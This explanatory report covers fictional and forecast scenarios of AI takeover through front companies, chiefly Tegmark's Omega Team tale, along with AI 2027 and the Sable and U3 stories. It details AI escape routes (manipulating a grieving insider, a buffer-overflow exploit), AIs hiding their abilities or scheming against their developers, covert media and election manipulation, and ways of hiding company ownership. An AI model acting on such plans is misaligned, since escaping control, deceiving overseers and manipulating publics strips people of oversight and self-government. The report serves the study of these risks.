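# Scenarios of a secret AI project that gains power through front companies

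## What does it mean for a secret AI project to grow through front companies?

In some fiction and forecasts about advanced AI, a small group secretly builds an AI system well ahead of anyone else's. The group uses the system to earn money, which it puts into companies that look unrelated to each other and to the group. Those companies sell products, buy property and computing power, run news channels and support politicians. By the time outsiders work out that the same group is behind them all, it is too strong to stop. The best-known version is the tale of the Omega Team in physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), excerpted in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*.

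The scenario combines two subjects that are rarely discussed together, hidden company ownership and the theory of very fast AI progress, and uses terms from both.

### Companies with a hidden owner

In an invented example, Anna runs a small AI laboratory and wants to sell what its system makes without her name on the products. She sets up Harbour Holdings, a firm with no staff or customers. Harbour owns two subsidiaries: Kite Games, which sells computer games, and Northlight, which runs a data centre. Anna hires Berg as Harbour's director. He also holds Harbour's shares in his own name, under a private agreement to vote and sign as Anna tells him. Anyone who looks up Kite in the company register finds that Harbour owns it, and that Berg is Harbour's director and shareholder.

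Kite and Northlight are front companies, firms that do real business under their own names while a hidden party controls them. Harbour is a shell company, a firm with no business of its own that holds assets or passes on ownership. Berg is a nominee, someone listed as director and owner on another person's behalf. Anna is the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls all three firms, whatever name is on the register. *Nominee Arrangements* (2024), a note by the Caribbean anti-money-laundering body CFATF, calls someone in Anna's role a "nominator" and states that a nominee director can never be the beneficial owner.

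This vocabulary comes from the fight against financial crime. FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, published the joint study *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* in 2018. It defines a front company as a working business used to disguise illicit financial activity. Anna's money need not be illicit. Kite may earn all its money by selling good games, in which case the only false information about it would be the name of the person in charge. Nominees are lawful in most countries, though FATF and the Egmont Group doubt the merits of using them.

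Across the 106 cases studied by FATF and the Egmont Group, shell companies were a key feature and nominees appeared in a large majority, while front companies were less common. Anna, however, depends on front companies. A launderer already has the money and mainly needs somewhere to put it, whereas Anna needs firms that trade, because they are supposed to earn money. Trading firms have offices, customers and press coverage, but as FATF and the Egmont Group put it, "visibility does not equate to transparency", and people can know a firm well without knowing who owns it.

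### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Without the AI, Anna would be an ordinary secretive investor. The idea that one group's AI could pull far ahead of everyone else's goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. His article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) began with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument assumes that each machine designs a better one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*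 (2026) uses the current term for this process, recursive self-improvement, and includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) splits the argument into premises that a critic can attack one at a time. He distinguishes AI of at least average human intelligence, AI+ that exceeds the most intelligent human, and AI++ that is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. Each holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will to go on, or active prevention. He grants that the argument assumes a measure of intelligence that works across different systems, and that someone might deny such a measure exists.

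These premises don't fix the pace. Chalmers takes "soon after" to mean within decades, which would be far too slow for a group that hopes to overtake the rest of the world before anyone notices. But he also shows how progress could speed up if a machine needs two years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and each successor can do the same in half the time its predecessor took. The generations then take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, a sum that never exceeds four. Chalmers acknowledges that physical limits would end the series at some point.

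Good wrongly expected his machine by 2000, and for decades the argument had no data behind it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by more than twenty researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now presents preliminary evidence that years of AI progress could happen in months or less. According to GovAI's summary of the same title, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

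That is still some way from an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that there is no agreed way to measure the automation of AI research. He also argues that with a fixed amount of computing power, automating more tasks only spreads the same machines more thinly, so an explosion also requires the AI to produce more research per unit of computing. The obvious way for a secret project to get around this limit is to buy more computing power, but that takes money and leaves traces. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers such self-improvement plausible with today's AI but thinks the field lacks even clear frameworks for thinking about its likely outcomes.

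### From a lead to power

*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines his term "decisive strategic advantage" as "technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A project with this advantage could use it to form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

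Historical leads look modest next to this. In the examples that Bostrom collected, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. An intelligence explosion matters because it would make the same few months worth far more. If ability doubles every T months, a project that is m months ahead is 2^(m/T) times as able as its follower. Take a lead of three months:

- with a doubling time of a year, the leader is about 1.2 times as able;
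- with a doubling time of a month, 8 times;
- with a doubling time of a week, about 8,000 times.

The follower in this sum makes no mistakes. It repeats every step of the leader exactly three months late and still ends up hopelessly behind. (The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has a scale on which one AI is 8 times as able as another.)

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a guest section for KatjaGrace's summary, doubts that a small group could outcompete the rest of the world. He argues that new technologies usually spread because the inventor gains more by selling or leasing them widely than by keeping them private, and that a small group with better tools still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity, which he calls conceivable but unlikely. A commenter, diegocaleiro,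 objected that outproducing a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, may be enough. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold jump would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

Both men are right to count output and armies here, because ability alone has no effect on the world. An AI in a locked room may know how to build a better battery, but somebody still has to buy the lithium, rent the factory and find customers. diegocaleiro makes the same point with a builder who becomes 10,000 times better at making houses and makes one for himself. The local economy would grow only once he started selling them. A capability lead gives power over other people only after its holder has turned it into money, which buys computing and labour, or into property such as factories and patents, or into influence over voters and officials. It also matters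 who controls the AI. Most technologies end up controlled by different parties, and KatjaGrace notes that if this happens with copies of AI systems, the systems could together be far more capable than all of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage.

It is unclear how long the conversion would take. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, the Hinton and Bengio paper warns that a small lead in AI could become a decisive advantage for a company or a state. The paper also says that technological breakthroughs may take time because someone has to build the supply chains, according to MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026). Christiano describes a shortcut in which AI research suddenly goes from a small part of the world economy to most of it, so that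 a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thinks this is not too likely, and it would have to take the rest of the world by surprise.

According to KatjaGrace, a successful project can either sell its products or hoard them in the hope of soon taking over. A project that uses front companies does something in between, keeping the AI but selling what the AI makes under other names. This report calls the strategy covert conversion, meaning turning a capability lead into money, property and influence while hiding the lead, the owner or the aim.

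### What the project can hide

Those are three separate secrets, and outsiders may learn one of them without the other two.

Northlight could rent out Anna's AI system to paying customers, who would soon measure how capable it is. They would still find Berg if they checked the register, and they would not know what Anna wants the money for. Bitcoin is a partial real example, and KatjaGrace lists it among cases worth studying for the secrecy of innovative projects. Anyone could run the software and read about its purpose, while the inventor used a pseudonym.

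Anna could also do the reverse and put her own name on both companies. People would know she owned both, but they would take her for a games entrepreneur with good instincts and not suspect the AI or the plan. The Omega Team begins in roughly this position. In the Nautilus excerpt, its colleagues know about the team and the chief executive behind it, but consider its members dreamers who are decades away from their goal. The Manhattan Project hid only the capability, since the world knew that the United States was fighting and wanted to win, but did not know about the bomb.

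A project's aim can also be public. A news channel may campaign for free trade every evening without telling viewers who pays for it or that an AI picks the stories. In a subtler version, from Tegmark's tale, the public aim hides another one. Commentators notice growing support for seven political slogans but miss their purpose, which is to wear down every existing centre of power.

Different evidence could reveal each of the project's secrets. Test results or inexplicably good products would point to its capability, and bank records would point to its owner. Its aim is probably the hardest to detect, since it may exist only in a few people's minds, and outsiders have to infer it from purchases and broadcasts that have innocent explanations.

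### People who control an AI, or an AI that acts for itself

Good predicted that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers omits this condition when he quotes the passage, but Tegmark includes it. Tegmark's characters take the condition seriously, so they cut their AI off from the internet and give up the lucrative games market, because a program on players' computers might let the AI escape.

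The hidden actor may be a group of people who control an AI, or an AI that pursues its own goals. Writers on AI risk usually treat these as separate dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI takeover and power-concentrating mechanisms as different challenges, and the Hinton and Bengio paper separates a loss of human control from the erosion of checks on power.

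An AI that controlled front companies could not own shares in them, as a person could, and it does not fit CFATF's definition of a nominator, which covers individuals, groups and legal persons. It would need humans to sign for it, and they might believe that they work for a reclusive investor. An investigator who followed the chain of ownership to the last human would then find a real person but miss the AI. A human group has a different weakness because its members can reveal the secret. Bostrom thought AI might help with such loyalty problems. According to KatjaGrace's summary, he also judged a superintelligence more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to form a singleton.

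In practice, the two kinds of actor could be hard to tell apart. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting under the same summary, imagines a takeover that looks like a world war between human factions, in which an AI advises one faction and somehow ends up in charge. The Omegas get their growth plan from the AI, along with advice on whom to bribe. If they never reject a recommendation, it is unclear how much control they have.

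### What the scenario requires

Covert conversion can end in a decisive strategic advantage only if six things go right over the same period, and achieving some of them makes others harder. For example, earning money quickly reduces how long insiders must stay silent, but it also makes the growth easier to notice.

1. A secret lead: the project's AI must be well ahead of all others and stay ahead, while rivals and governments fail to learn of it.
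2. Fast earnings: the AI must bring in large sums before competitors catch up, in markets that accept its products without asking how they came about.
3. Hidden ownership: banks, regulators and business partners must deal with the companies for years without reaching the beneficial owner.
4. Media influence: control of news outlets must change what people believe and how they vote, by enough to matter.
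5. Unnoticed growth: the project must add computing power, staff and market share without giving itself away. Bostrom thought that authorities would find very large projects easy to monitor and small, deliberately secret ones hard to trace, and a successful project has to grow from the second kind into the first.
6. Silent insiders: everyone who knows the secret must keep it, including those who quit, quarrel with the others or change their minds about the plan.

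## How does the Omega Team take over the world unnoticed?

In the tale of the Omega Team, all six of these things go right. Tegmark (2017) sets the story, from *Life 3.0*, in the economy of his own day, although most researchers at the time guessed that human-level AI was decades away. He adds in a footnote that the plan should become easier as people can order more services online with no questions asked. The team's AI, Prometheus, starts out far behind humans in many areas, including social skills. The Omegas have focused on making it good at programming AI systems, because they believe Good's argument and expect such a machine to teach itself the rest.

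The Omega Team's takeover goes only partly unnoticed. Outsiders see the films, inventions and election results, and some guess early on that an AI is involved, but they don't connect these things to each other or to a single team.

### The first weekend

The Omegas start Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning, after telling their families they are on a corporate retreat. Prometheus runs in a locked server room with a stored copy of much of the web. At first it programs slightly worse than the team does, but vastly faster. Version 2.0 is ready by 10 a.m., version 5.0 by 2 p.m. and version 10.0 by nightfall. In the book's fourth chapter, Tegmark attributes this pace to what Bostrom calls a hardware overhang. The team had made up for poor software with huge amounts of hardware, so Prometheus could improve many times over by rewriting its software, without waiting months for new machines.

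That evening the team starts earning money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where customers pay people to do small tasks such as transcribing a recording or classifying images. Prometheus can do about half of the task categories acceptably. For each of these, it writes a small program that does only that kind of task. The Omegas run the programs on computers rented from Amazon's cloud business and earn more than two dollars for every dollar they spend on rent.

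At this stage, the Omegas hide both what their AI can do and who controls it. Customers think people did the work, and Amazon thinks it is paying thousands of separate workers, because the Omegas have spent months opening accounts in the names of invented people. The team's own company doesn't notice either, because the Omegas no longer need to ask its chief financial officer for cash.

Customers pay after about eight hours and the Omegas reinvest at once, so their money doubles every eight hours. Three doublings a day produce the eightfold daily growth in the tale. Doubling every eight hours also means growing by about 9% an hour (the eighth root of 2 is about 1.09), which matches Tegmark's figure.

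Tegmark doesn't say how much money the team started with, but his figures allow an estimate. If the stake doubled steadily every eight hours from 8 p.m. on Friday, it had grown 11.3-fold by the start of Sunday and 90.5-fold by the end. Sunday's profit of about $1 million was therefore about 79 times the original stake. That puts the stake at about $13,000, which a few well-paid researchers could cover from their savings.

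The Omegas' income then stops growing at about $1 million a day, because they are using up MTurk's supply of tasks and can't earn more without drawing attention.

### Why the team sells films instead of games

For their next step, the Omega Team first considered the stock market. Nearly all of them had turned down jobs building AI for hedge funds. But new rules on derivatives limited what they could do, and they expected far better returns from selling their own products. They also thought of having Prometheus hack into companies for inside information, but decided the profit wasn't worth the risk of attracting attention.

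Computer games looked much better. The Omegas were confident that Prometheus could make a hit in a day with $1 million of computing, and they planned to have it pose as human fans online. If the game earned $250 million in a week, they would have doubled their money about eight times in eight days (2⁸ = 256), a return of 3% an hour. This is far slower than MTurk, since eight days at the MTurk rate would multiply the money almost 17-million-fold, though Tegmark calls it only slightly worse. The advantage of games is that the market is big enough for the money to keep growing, and the team expected to reach $10 billion before long.

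A cybersecurity specialist on the team talks them out of it. Nobody can fully understand a complicated program written by Prometheus, so the team can't rule out that it would start spreading itself online. The MTurk programs are safer because they run inside "Pandora's Box", a virtual machine (a program that imitates a very bare computer). In the transcription jobs, the program takes in one audio file and puts out one text. The box then erases its memory and reinstalls the program, so the program can't learn from one job to the next.

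A game can't run in such a box because it needs full access to the player's hardware. A skilled player might also take the code apart, find Pandora's Box and wonder what was inside, which could expose the secret. For the same reasons, the team gives up the market for other software, which is worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The Omegas look for products that are valuable, purely digital and easy to understand, and settle on animated films. On Sunday morning Prometheus is still bad at making them. It watches a few hundred, at about a minute each, and by evening the team is watching Prometheus's first film. Rendering it has used up most of the day's $1 million.

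The streaming site opens the following Friday with three series of three 45-minute episodes. If the first film lasted 90 minutes, the nine episodes contain four and a half times as much footage and cost roughly $4 million to render at the same price per minute. The team earns about that much on MTurk from Monday to Thursday, so little remains for the advertising it also buys, although rendering gets much cheaper over the next two weeks.

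### A media company with invented suppliers

The media company is famous, but viewers don't know who controls it or how it makes its series. It claims to buy most of them from independent producers, typically high-tech startups in low-income regions. The supposed suppliers are in places like Tiruchchirappalli and Yakutsk, which few journalists will bother to visit. The Omegas hire people there only for marketing and administration, and these employees tell anyone who asks that the production team is elsewhere and isn't giving interviews.

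Animation helps the story along because nobody asks who the actors are. Prometheus soon learns to simulate actors who look completely human, and the Omegas hold this back so as not to give themselves away. They also hire real screenwriters as foils. The network of subcontractors is so confusing that most employees assume that somebody else, somewhere else, is doing most of the work. (Tegmark calls the firms behind all this shell companies, although many of them are fronts.)

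The first episode of a series is free and the others cost 49 cents. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three months. Tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings, so revenue doubles about every 18 days over those two months.

| Activity | What grows | Figures in the tale | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary investing | Capital | 9% a year | About 8 years |
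| MTurk | Capital | Eightfold a day | 8 hours |
| Games (rejected) | Capital | $1 million to $250 million in eight days | 1 day |
| Films | Daily revenue | $10 million to $100 million in two months | About 18 days |

The film business takes about 55 times as long to double as the MTurk scheme, though the comparison is rough because capital and revenue are different measures. To make $100 million a day at 49 cents an episode, the business still has to sell more than 200 million episodes daily.

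Success on this scale brings what the Nautilus excerpt calls "unwanted attention", including open speculation that the company has strong AI. The Omegas respond with a disinformation campaign run by newly hired spokespeople in a Manhattan office. Tegmark calls the campaign only "fairly successful", so presumably some people still believe the rumour. No rival, tax office or intelligence service in the tale checks the claim, even though the firm's run rate is now above $36 billion and a visit to its suppliers would expose the deception.

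Tegmark doesn't strongly defend this part of the plot. In the fourth chapter he writes that hiding such a large project from state surveillance would be challenging even in 2017, and that progress in AI may make it harder. He sketches another ending, in which armed federal agents storm the headquarters, arrest the Omegas and take Prometheus for the government. The raiders might even be working for a foreign state or a competitor.

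### Data centres, laboratories and patents

By this point the Omegas need so much computing that renting it would attract suspicion. They hire engineers to build data centres around the world, each owned by a shell company with no visible link to the others. Locals hear that these are "green data centers", which is partly true, since they run largely on solar power. The staff believe they are running an ordinary commercial cloud service and know only that someone handles the sales remotely. Because the Omegas can't hide buildings of that size, they lie about who owns the machines and what they are used for.

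Prometheus also finds ways to build much better computer hardware. The quickest way to make it would be to let Prometheus control a robot factory, but the Omegas are too afraid that it would break out. They hire scientists and engineers at several sites to test and build the designs, giving them research reports written by Prometheus and pretending that colleagues at the other sites wrote them. Since Prometheus has already worked out the next steps, progress depends mainly on how fast people can learn. Within two years the engineers have built the best computer hardware in the world, and the Omegas keep all of it for Prometheus.

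The Omega Team sells its other inventions openly, under many names. A South Korean startup launches a battery that stores twice the energy of a laptop battery in half the mass. A Finnish firm sells a cheap solar panel with twice the efficiency of its best competitors, and a German firm has a wire that superconducts at room temperature. Each breakthrough comes from a different company in a different country, so no single firm seems to have invented an implausible amount. People notice the boom and talk of a golden age for science. Lawyers hide the common owner behind a series of intermediaries, and proxies file the patents.

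Most of these companies stay off the stock exchange. They say that profit-hungry shareholders would block their spending on community projects, but staying private also lets them avoid the disclosures required of listed companies. The community projects are real and popular, and often employ people who lost their jobs to the new technology. Local politicians receive generous donations and a share of the credit. The companies have allies more powerful than the competitors they antagonize.

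### From trusted news to a world government

Within a year of the launch, the Omegas add free news channels that carry no advertising and lose money on purpose. They present the channels as a public service, and now hide their aim as well as their ownership. The films pay for everything, including high salaries for reporters, who do honest and often excellent work. In politically divided countries, the Omegas run a separate channel for each side, apparently under different owners, or use proxies to buy the most influential existing channels.

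The news channels are usually first with a story, and people credit a web service that pays the public for tips. Often, though, Prometheus finds the story by monitoring the internet in real time. This is odd for an AI with no internet connection, unless the Omegas constantly supply it with a copy of what is online.

Where governments censor the news, the channels comply at first. Competitors can't make a profit against a better-funded, free product, and more and more of them sell, usually to a consortium that "later turned out to be controlled by the Omegas". At least some of the ownership therefore becomes known, though Tegmark doesn't say when or whether anyone objected.

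About two years after the launch, the channels move from winning their audience's trust to persuading it. Sharp observers have already noticed a gentle push toward the political centre. The channels now carry touching stories about life in enemy countries, investigations of people who profit from conflict, and blockbusters about nuclear war. They also report on new disarmament studies funded by scientific organisations that have received large donations from the new tech companies. Omega-owned firms also offer excellent online courses, many of them free. Some contain "persuasion sequences", in which each video shifts the viewer's opinion a little and makes them want to watch the next.

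Commentators can see the resulting agenda, which consists of seven slogans:

1. Democracy
2. Tax cuts
3. Cuts to government social services
4. Military spending cuts
5. Free trade
6. Open borders
7. Socially responsible companies

Slogans 2 to 6 weaken the state. Democracy helps because the Omegas have more influence over who wins an election than over an unelected ruler. Socially responsible companies take over services that governments used to provide. At this stage, the cover story is the agenda itself, which many people would support anyway.

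It also divides the opposition. The right finds most of its slogans taken, while the tax cuts mostly help its high-tech competitors. The left dislikes free trade and the cuts to services, but is delighted by the military cuts and the fall in poverty. Polls show that most voters think their lives are improving.

Tegmark explains this popularity mathematically. Before Prometheus, the poorest half of humanity earned only about 4% of the world's income, so the companies could win these people over with a modest fraction of their profits. But doubling the income of the poorest half would take another 4% or so of world income, which is as little as a fifth of the companies' profits only if those profits reach about 20% of world income. The explanation therefore works only late in the story, when the Omegas already own a large part of the economy.

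Parties running on the seven slogans win repeated landslides with candidates picked by Prometheus. A group of companies then founds the Humanitarian Alliance, a non-governmental organisation, supposedly to coordinate their community projects. It provides the best schools and social services, and many people feel more loyal to it than to their own country. Its budget grows until it far exceeds those of all governments combined. A few dictators resist violently and fall in carefully arranged coups or uprisings.

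Investment firms may have the best clue to what is going on. Their trading algorithms have stopped working, as if someone were always outsmarting them, while the global stock market keeps losing value. But traders and media critics each see only the changes in their own field, and in Tegmark's story events move too fast for the losers to organise a response.

The tale ends with the Omegas in charge but leaves open what they want. Tegmark writes in the fourth chapter that he doesn't know. He suggests that the chief executive may have had goals like Hitler's or Stalin's all along and hidden them until he had enough power. In that case, the chief executive would also have deceived the idealists he had picked for the team.

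### How Prometheus might break free

The takeover lasts for years, largely because the Omegas are afraid of their own AI, Prometheus. After the first weekend, they slow to a pace that Tegmark calls "glacial" by Prometheus's standard. Their caution leads them to forgo games, software and robot factories, and it gives other people more time to stop them.

Tegmark thinks that Prometheus would probably try to escape, even without human feelings. He supposes that its goal is to help humanity flourish as fast as possible, and compares its position to that of an adult whom five-year-olds have locked up and told to help them after a disease killed everyone else. The children are so afraid of an escape that they won't let the adult show them how to plant food. Even an adult who only wants the best for them would try to get out, because they are in the way. It makes no difference that the Omegas chose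 the goal, just as people use birth control even though evolution gave them a desire for sex for the sake of reproduction.

In the most detailed escape, Prometheus works out from typing habits that one of the people at its terminal is Steve, a junior Omega whose wife has recently died. It shows him a convincing simulation of her. On the second night he brings her old laptop and connects it, which seems harmless because it isn't online. Prometheus breaks into it through an old security hole and installs hidden software. When Steve takes the laptop home, the software gets out through a neighbour's wireless network and attacks the team's gateway computer from outside. Stricter rules, such as always having two people at the terminal, might have stopped this. But Tegmark doubts they would be enough, because Prometheus could offer a whole group what it craved.

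Another route is the film business. The Omegas choose films because they think them safe, but within weeks they are releasing too many to check by hand. A video file can cause a buffer overflow, in which a piece of data is too large for the space that the player program has set aside for it. The excess spills into the memory that holds the program and changes what the program does.

Once free, Prometheus follows the same plan without the caution. It earns its first million on MTurk in a day, using hacked computers, and then sells the games that the Omegas were afraid of. It hires human spokespeople for its network of companies. They believe they work for a large organisation and would tell an investigator so, but almost everyone they meet on video calls, including their bosses, is a simulation.

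Tegmark says these scenarios mainly show that "we're pretty clueless" about what will happen, and he doesn't present them as a forecast. He starts with the fastest and most dramatic ones because he thinks people need to understand them well enough to take precautions, unless they can convince themselves that these are extremely unlikely. He also notes that all the team's profits depend on nobody else having comparable AI. Competitors would drive the price of MTurk tasks, and the team's other quick profits, down to almost nothing. The economist Robin Hanson disputes that a single project could get so far ahead.

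### Impett's objections

Leonardo Impett, who reviewed the book for New Left Review, calls the tale "Asimov-esque". He complains that the book has more detail about the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work, let alone their role in global capitalism. In his view, Tegmark also shows little interest in the practical difficulties engineers would face in building a superintelligence. Impett distrusts Tegmark's circles as well. He says AI safety did not grow out of the worries of engineers in machine-learning laboratories, and that it includes a number of wealthy industrialists.

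The complaint about capitalism is about the whole book, but it also applies to the Omega Team story. In the story, Amazon, the patent offices and the companies' customers mainly get fooled, and banks don't appear at all.

Impett's most specific objection concerns how Prometheus learns. Tegmark argues that any universal computer can perform the same computations as any other, and concludes that intelligence needs no body, only an internet connection. Impett replies that this conclusion doesn't follow. He writes that all AI researchers accept Turing's proof about universal computers, yet many doubt that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter instead of by touching things. Prometheus learns from a stored copy of the web that includes both sites.

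Language models, which learn mostly from text, have since weakened this doubt for work that people do at a screen, such as programming. The doubt is still reasonable for batteries and drugs, where someone has to test whether an idea works. Tegmark partly accepts this, since he leaves the testing to human engineers and puts his cancer drug through an ordinary Phase II trial. But he also lets Prometheus predict the results so well that the slow cycles of trial and error almost disappear.

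## How do other stories and forecasts hide the project?

Few other scenarios give companies as large a role as Tegmark's does. The hidden actor is usually an AI, or a person who controls one, inside a well-known developer. The money comes from the developer's ordinary sales or from theft. In nearly all of these stories, the actor still needs human helpers to sign papers, vote on committees and move equipment.

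### Bostrom's covert phase

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains an outline that fits most later stories. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary from the same reading group as KatjaGrace's, a takeover might have four phases:

1. Pre-criticality: researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself.
2. Recursive self-improvement: the AI takes over most of that work and brings about an intelligence explosion.
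3. Covert preparation: it makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if it needs to, escapes from human control.
4. Overt implementation: it carries out the plan in the open, perhaps killing humans at the outset so that they can't oppose it.

Earning money plays a small part in Bostrom's account of how an AI could take control. He names six "superpowers" that could help it: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Economic productivity would bring in money to spend on the takeover, but an AI that is good enough at hacking can steal money and hardware instead, so it may not need a business. A skill also counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined.

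Readers of the summary disagreed about whether money alone would be enough. One worried that an AI that could only trade shares might make trillions of dollars and so give its masters a great deal of power. Another replied that the world would shut down the stock markets before it let a single actor dominate them. But people would first have to notice that a single actor was winning, and the investment firms in Tegmark's tale never do.

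In a review of the book that the summary quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the outline's assumption that much more intelligence brings much more power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity made humans dominant. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He suggests that a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse. If he is right, an AI could prepare in secret for years and gain little power.

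### Secrets inside a famous company

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, an invented American company that leads the field. OpenBrain is open about its identity, and there are no front companies in the story. It sells access to its models, earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing that year.

OpenBrain hides how good its best models are. In January 2027 it decides not to release Agent-2 and uses it for research instead. Only an "elite silo" knows what the model can do: the team itself, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen government officials, and the Chinese spies who have been inside OpenBrain for years. The Chinese government therefore knows far more about Agent-2 than the British government does, and it also steals the model. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's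 AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only external deployment, so the promise doesn't cover Agent-2.

The public gets weaker models than OpenBrain uses itself, and gets them months later. Agent-3 starts work in March, and a smaller version goes on sale in July. By June, OpenBrain is making about a year's worth of ordinary progress in algorithms every month, so a four-month delay hides far more than it would in a normal industry. Outsiders can learn little from its products about what it has in reserve.

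In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo about Agent-4, the company's newest model. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the government puts its own people on a committee that oversees the company. The memo also argues that Agent-4 is secretly working against its makers. But the evidence is inconclusive and the Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so in one of the story's two endings the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model.

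The leak therefore exposes the capability but not the aim. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's interests. The successor becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials and gains influence by slanting its advice and trading favours. *AI 2027* describes this as ordinary lobbying, and claims that the plot would work even if the AI were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. The few people who warn about it fail to persuade others, because earlier warnings about AI didn't come true. Everyone else learns of the aim when the AI kills almost all of them in 2030.

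In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's chief executive secretly makes the company's AIs loyal to himself. The AIs then help persuade the government to merge all American computing power into one project. The heads of the rival companies think they share control of it, a little like nominees who don't know they are nominees. The president ends up in the same position, holding the title without the power. Nobody ever exposes the plot, and the chief executive's dominance becomes a joke, then a meme, and finally something people take for granted.

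The group gives odds for this. Its members put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided that no AI takes over first. The story itself requires four things:

- Developers can give AIs the goals they intend.
- Other people can't reliably check what those goals are.
- One company has a commanding lead.
- Its chief executive wants power badly enough to try.

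The group admits that the first two are in tension, since a developer who can't check an AI's goals can hardly be sure that it set them correctly. It also notes that, from outside, a chief executive with a loyal AI looks basically the same as one whose AI is using him and will later turn on him.

A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* at the forum LessWrong doubts that the AI's subtle manipulation, for example of social media, would be enough. The commenter thinks it could raise the odds of success at most tenfold, so odds of 1 to 1,000 would rise only to 1 to 100. The commenter calls this a low-confidence guess because it depends on how hard it is to shift political power this way.

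### AIs that hire people

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagine an AI called Sable, made by a company called Galvanic. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Galvanic tests Sable overnight on 200,000 graphics chips and asks it to solve hard mathematical problems. Sable proves a few modest theorems but deliberately avoids the famous Riemann Hypothesis, because a proof would attract too much attention.

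After Galvanic releases Sable to business customers, a stolen copy sets up on 2,000 chips, 1% of the number used in the test. It either pays for them through some mixture of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud and blackmail, or diverts computing power from existing server farms. Later, copies of Sable also earn wages as remote freelancers, using AI-generated video in job interviews. This is close to the Omegas' first scheme on MTurk, where invented people also did real work.

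Sable relies on helpers for what it can't do without a body or a legal name. Human proxies front its social media accounts, and an intermediary keeps advanced robots for it in a remote barn. Sable also bribes some researchers and funds laboratories abroad. Galvanic comes close to being an unwitting front company, because Sable has secretly designed the model that Galvanic sells to the public. When Sable causes a pandemic, the authorities arrest a researcher who thought he was making a cure. The survivors then give the public version of Sable every graphics chip in the world, because it can design treatments.

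*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) tells a similar story about an AI called U3, which pretends to cooperate while it gains control of its developer's infrastructure and spreads to rival countries. U3 recruits human collaborators and prepares hidden industrial bases, so it has property as well as computers. It then uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between major powers.

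Novelists wrote about AIs working through hired people long before forecasters did. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), an AI called Wintermute wants to merge with another AI, and a special police force exists to prevent this. Wintermute acts through Armitage, a former officer whose broken mind it has rebuilt. Armitage hires a hacker and a bodyguard for a break-in and pays them well. They become suspicious of him, investigate, and find Wintermute before the job is over.

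In Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* (2006), a game designer leaves behind a program that starts to act when it reads the news of his death. It recruits people through his online games and takes control of companies through their computer networks. The police find out fairly early who wrote it, but this doesn't help them much because he is dead.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which treats hired helpers as a legal problem, argues that AI agents could soon plan a crime and carry it out partly through human "taskers", each of whom knows only a piece of the plan, as in a heist film. A user might have ordered the crime, the agent might be misaligned, or an outsider might have given it false instructions. The heist comparison suggests a risk for the mastermind, because the original plan fails in almost every heist film. Hired staff can also start asking who pays them, as Gibson's hacker and bodyguard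 do.

### Does anyone still hide the owner?

The table compares the Omega tale with six other scenarios. In one, from *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an AI inside a major laboratory spends several weeks collecting extra computing power through requests that look legitimate. By the time researchers notice the strange use of resources, copies of the AI are running elsewhere.

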